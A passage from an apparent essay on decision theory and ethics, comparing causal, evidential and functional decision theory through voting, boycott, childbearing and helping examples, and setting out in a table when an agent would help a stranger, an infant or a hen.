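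EDT is not a good substitute. Suppose Molly believes that Stephen will probably win only if an economic depression is already inevitable. Voting for him would be evidence of a depression, so under EDT she might stay at home, even though her vote can't cause one. If she were already certain that Stephen's other supporters would vote, her own vote would give her no new evidence about what they will do. People who ask "what if everyone did that?" usually want to do their part even when they are certain that others will do theirs.

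In another of the paper's examples, Jimmy is deciding whether to buy a can of cola from a company whose mine is poisoning people nearby. The company would close the mine only if enough customers boycotted the drink. Suppose 20,000 boycotters would be enough, closing the mine is worth 100,000 units of welfare, and each can gives its buyer 1 unit. If Jimmy considers only what his own purchase causes, he buys the can. If 30,000 customers decide as he does, by refusing they give up 30,000 units and gain 100,000, so he refrains. If only 5,000 do, they would give up 5,000 units and the mine would stay open, so he may as well buy the can.

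Agents who use the same decision procedure need not all do the same thing. For example, Umberto thinks that half the population reasons as he does, and that there will be an environmental catastrophe if more than a third of that half have children. If his procedure returned "have children" whatever his circumstances, too many people would have them. So he asks how strongly he wants a child compared with the others who reason as he does, and has one only if he is in the top third.

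It is hard to decide who counts as similar. The paper lets a moral philosopher adjust this part of the theory to match her convictions about how far people should generalise. That is acceptable if the aim is to describe a moral outlook. But if FDT is supposed to tell Molly how to get what she wants, she can't choose how many people's decisions vary with hers. If human decisions are hardly linked at all, as Dai guessed in 2025, the factual version gives her little reason to vote. If she counts more voters as similar because she thinks she ought to, her reason to vote depends on a moral conviction.

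Either way, the people living near the mine matter because Jimmy's account of the good includes their health. They don't have to predict him, bargain with him or decide anything in order to matter. An agent who valued only paperclips could use the same formula to overcome free riding among paperclip makers and would still ignore the people near the mine.

### A stranger, an infant and a hen

Suppose an agent can help a stranger she will never meet again, an abandoned infant, or a hen caught in a fence. In each case she loses 10 by helping, the one she helps gains 50, and nobody will ever find out.

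| View | Stranger | Infant | Hen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-interest under CDT** | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| **Counterfactual moral concern** | Helps if his choices are linked closely enough to hers | Helps if the adults who raised her chose for the same reasons | Leaves |
| **Value trade** | Helps if her partners value his good enough | Helps if her partners value infants enough | Helps if her partners value hens enough |
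| **Veil of ignorance** | Helps | Helps | Helps if she might have been a hen |
| **Generalized act consequentialism** | Helps if his good counts enough | Helps if the infant's good counts enough | Helps if the hen's good counts enough |

The stranger is the easiest case for counterfactual moral concern. If he and the agent are equally likely to be the one in need, she gains from a policy of helping as long as m is greater than 0.2.

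Drescher's argument might extend that concern to the infant. Although infants never decide whether to help, everyone who does decide was once an infant. The agent could help because the adults who once looked after her were choosing for similar reasons, just as Ann helps Ben because Carl's similar choice benefits her. She receives 50 once and gives up 10 once, so m again has to exceed 0.2. She would have to count help that she knows she has already received, which a follower of EDT would not do. The argument also fails for an infant who she knows will never be able to reason, if helping such an infant is a different kind of choice, because nobody now deciding was ever such an infant.

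None of the agents making the decision was ever a hen either. If the agent's trading partners give a hen one twentieth of a person's weight, as in the earlier example, freeing it from the fence is worth 2.5 to them and costs 10, so the agent leaves it there. For the agent to free it, they would have to give it more than a fifth of a person's weight.

If the agent herself gives the hen's good a quarter of the weight of her own, freeing it is worth 12.5 to her. She then frees it as readily under CDT as under FDT, because her act is enough to free it. The two theories can lead her to act differently when she buys eggs from caged hens. Buying one box fewer will almost certainly make no difference to any farm, so under CDT she may see little reason to stop. As a generalized act consequentialist, she stops if so many other shoppers decide as she does that farmers would keep fewer hens in cages.
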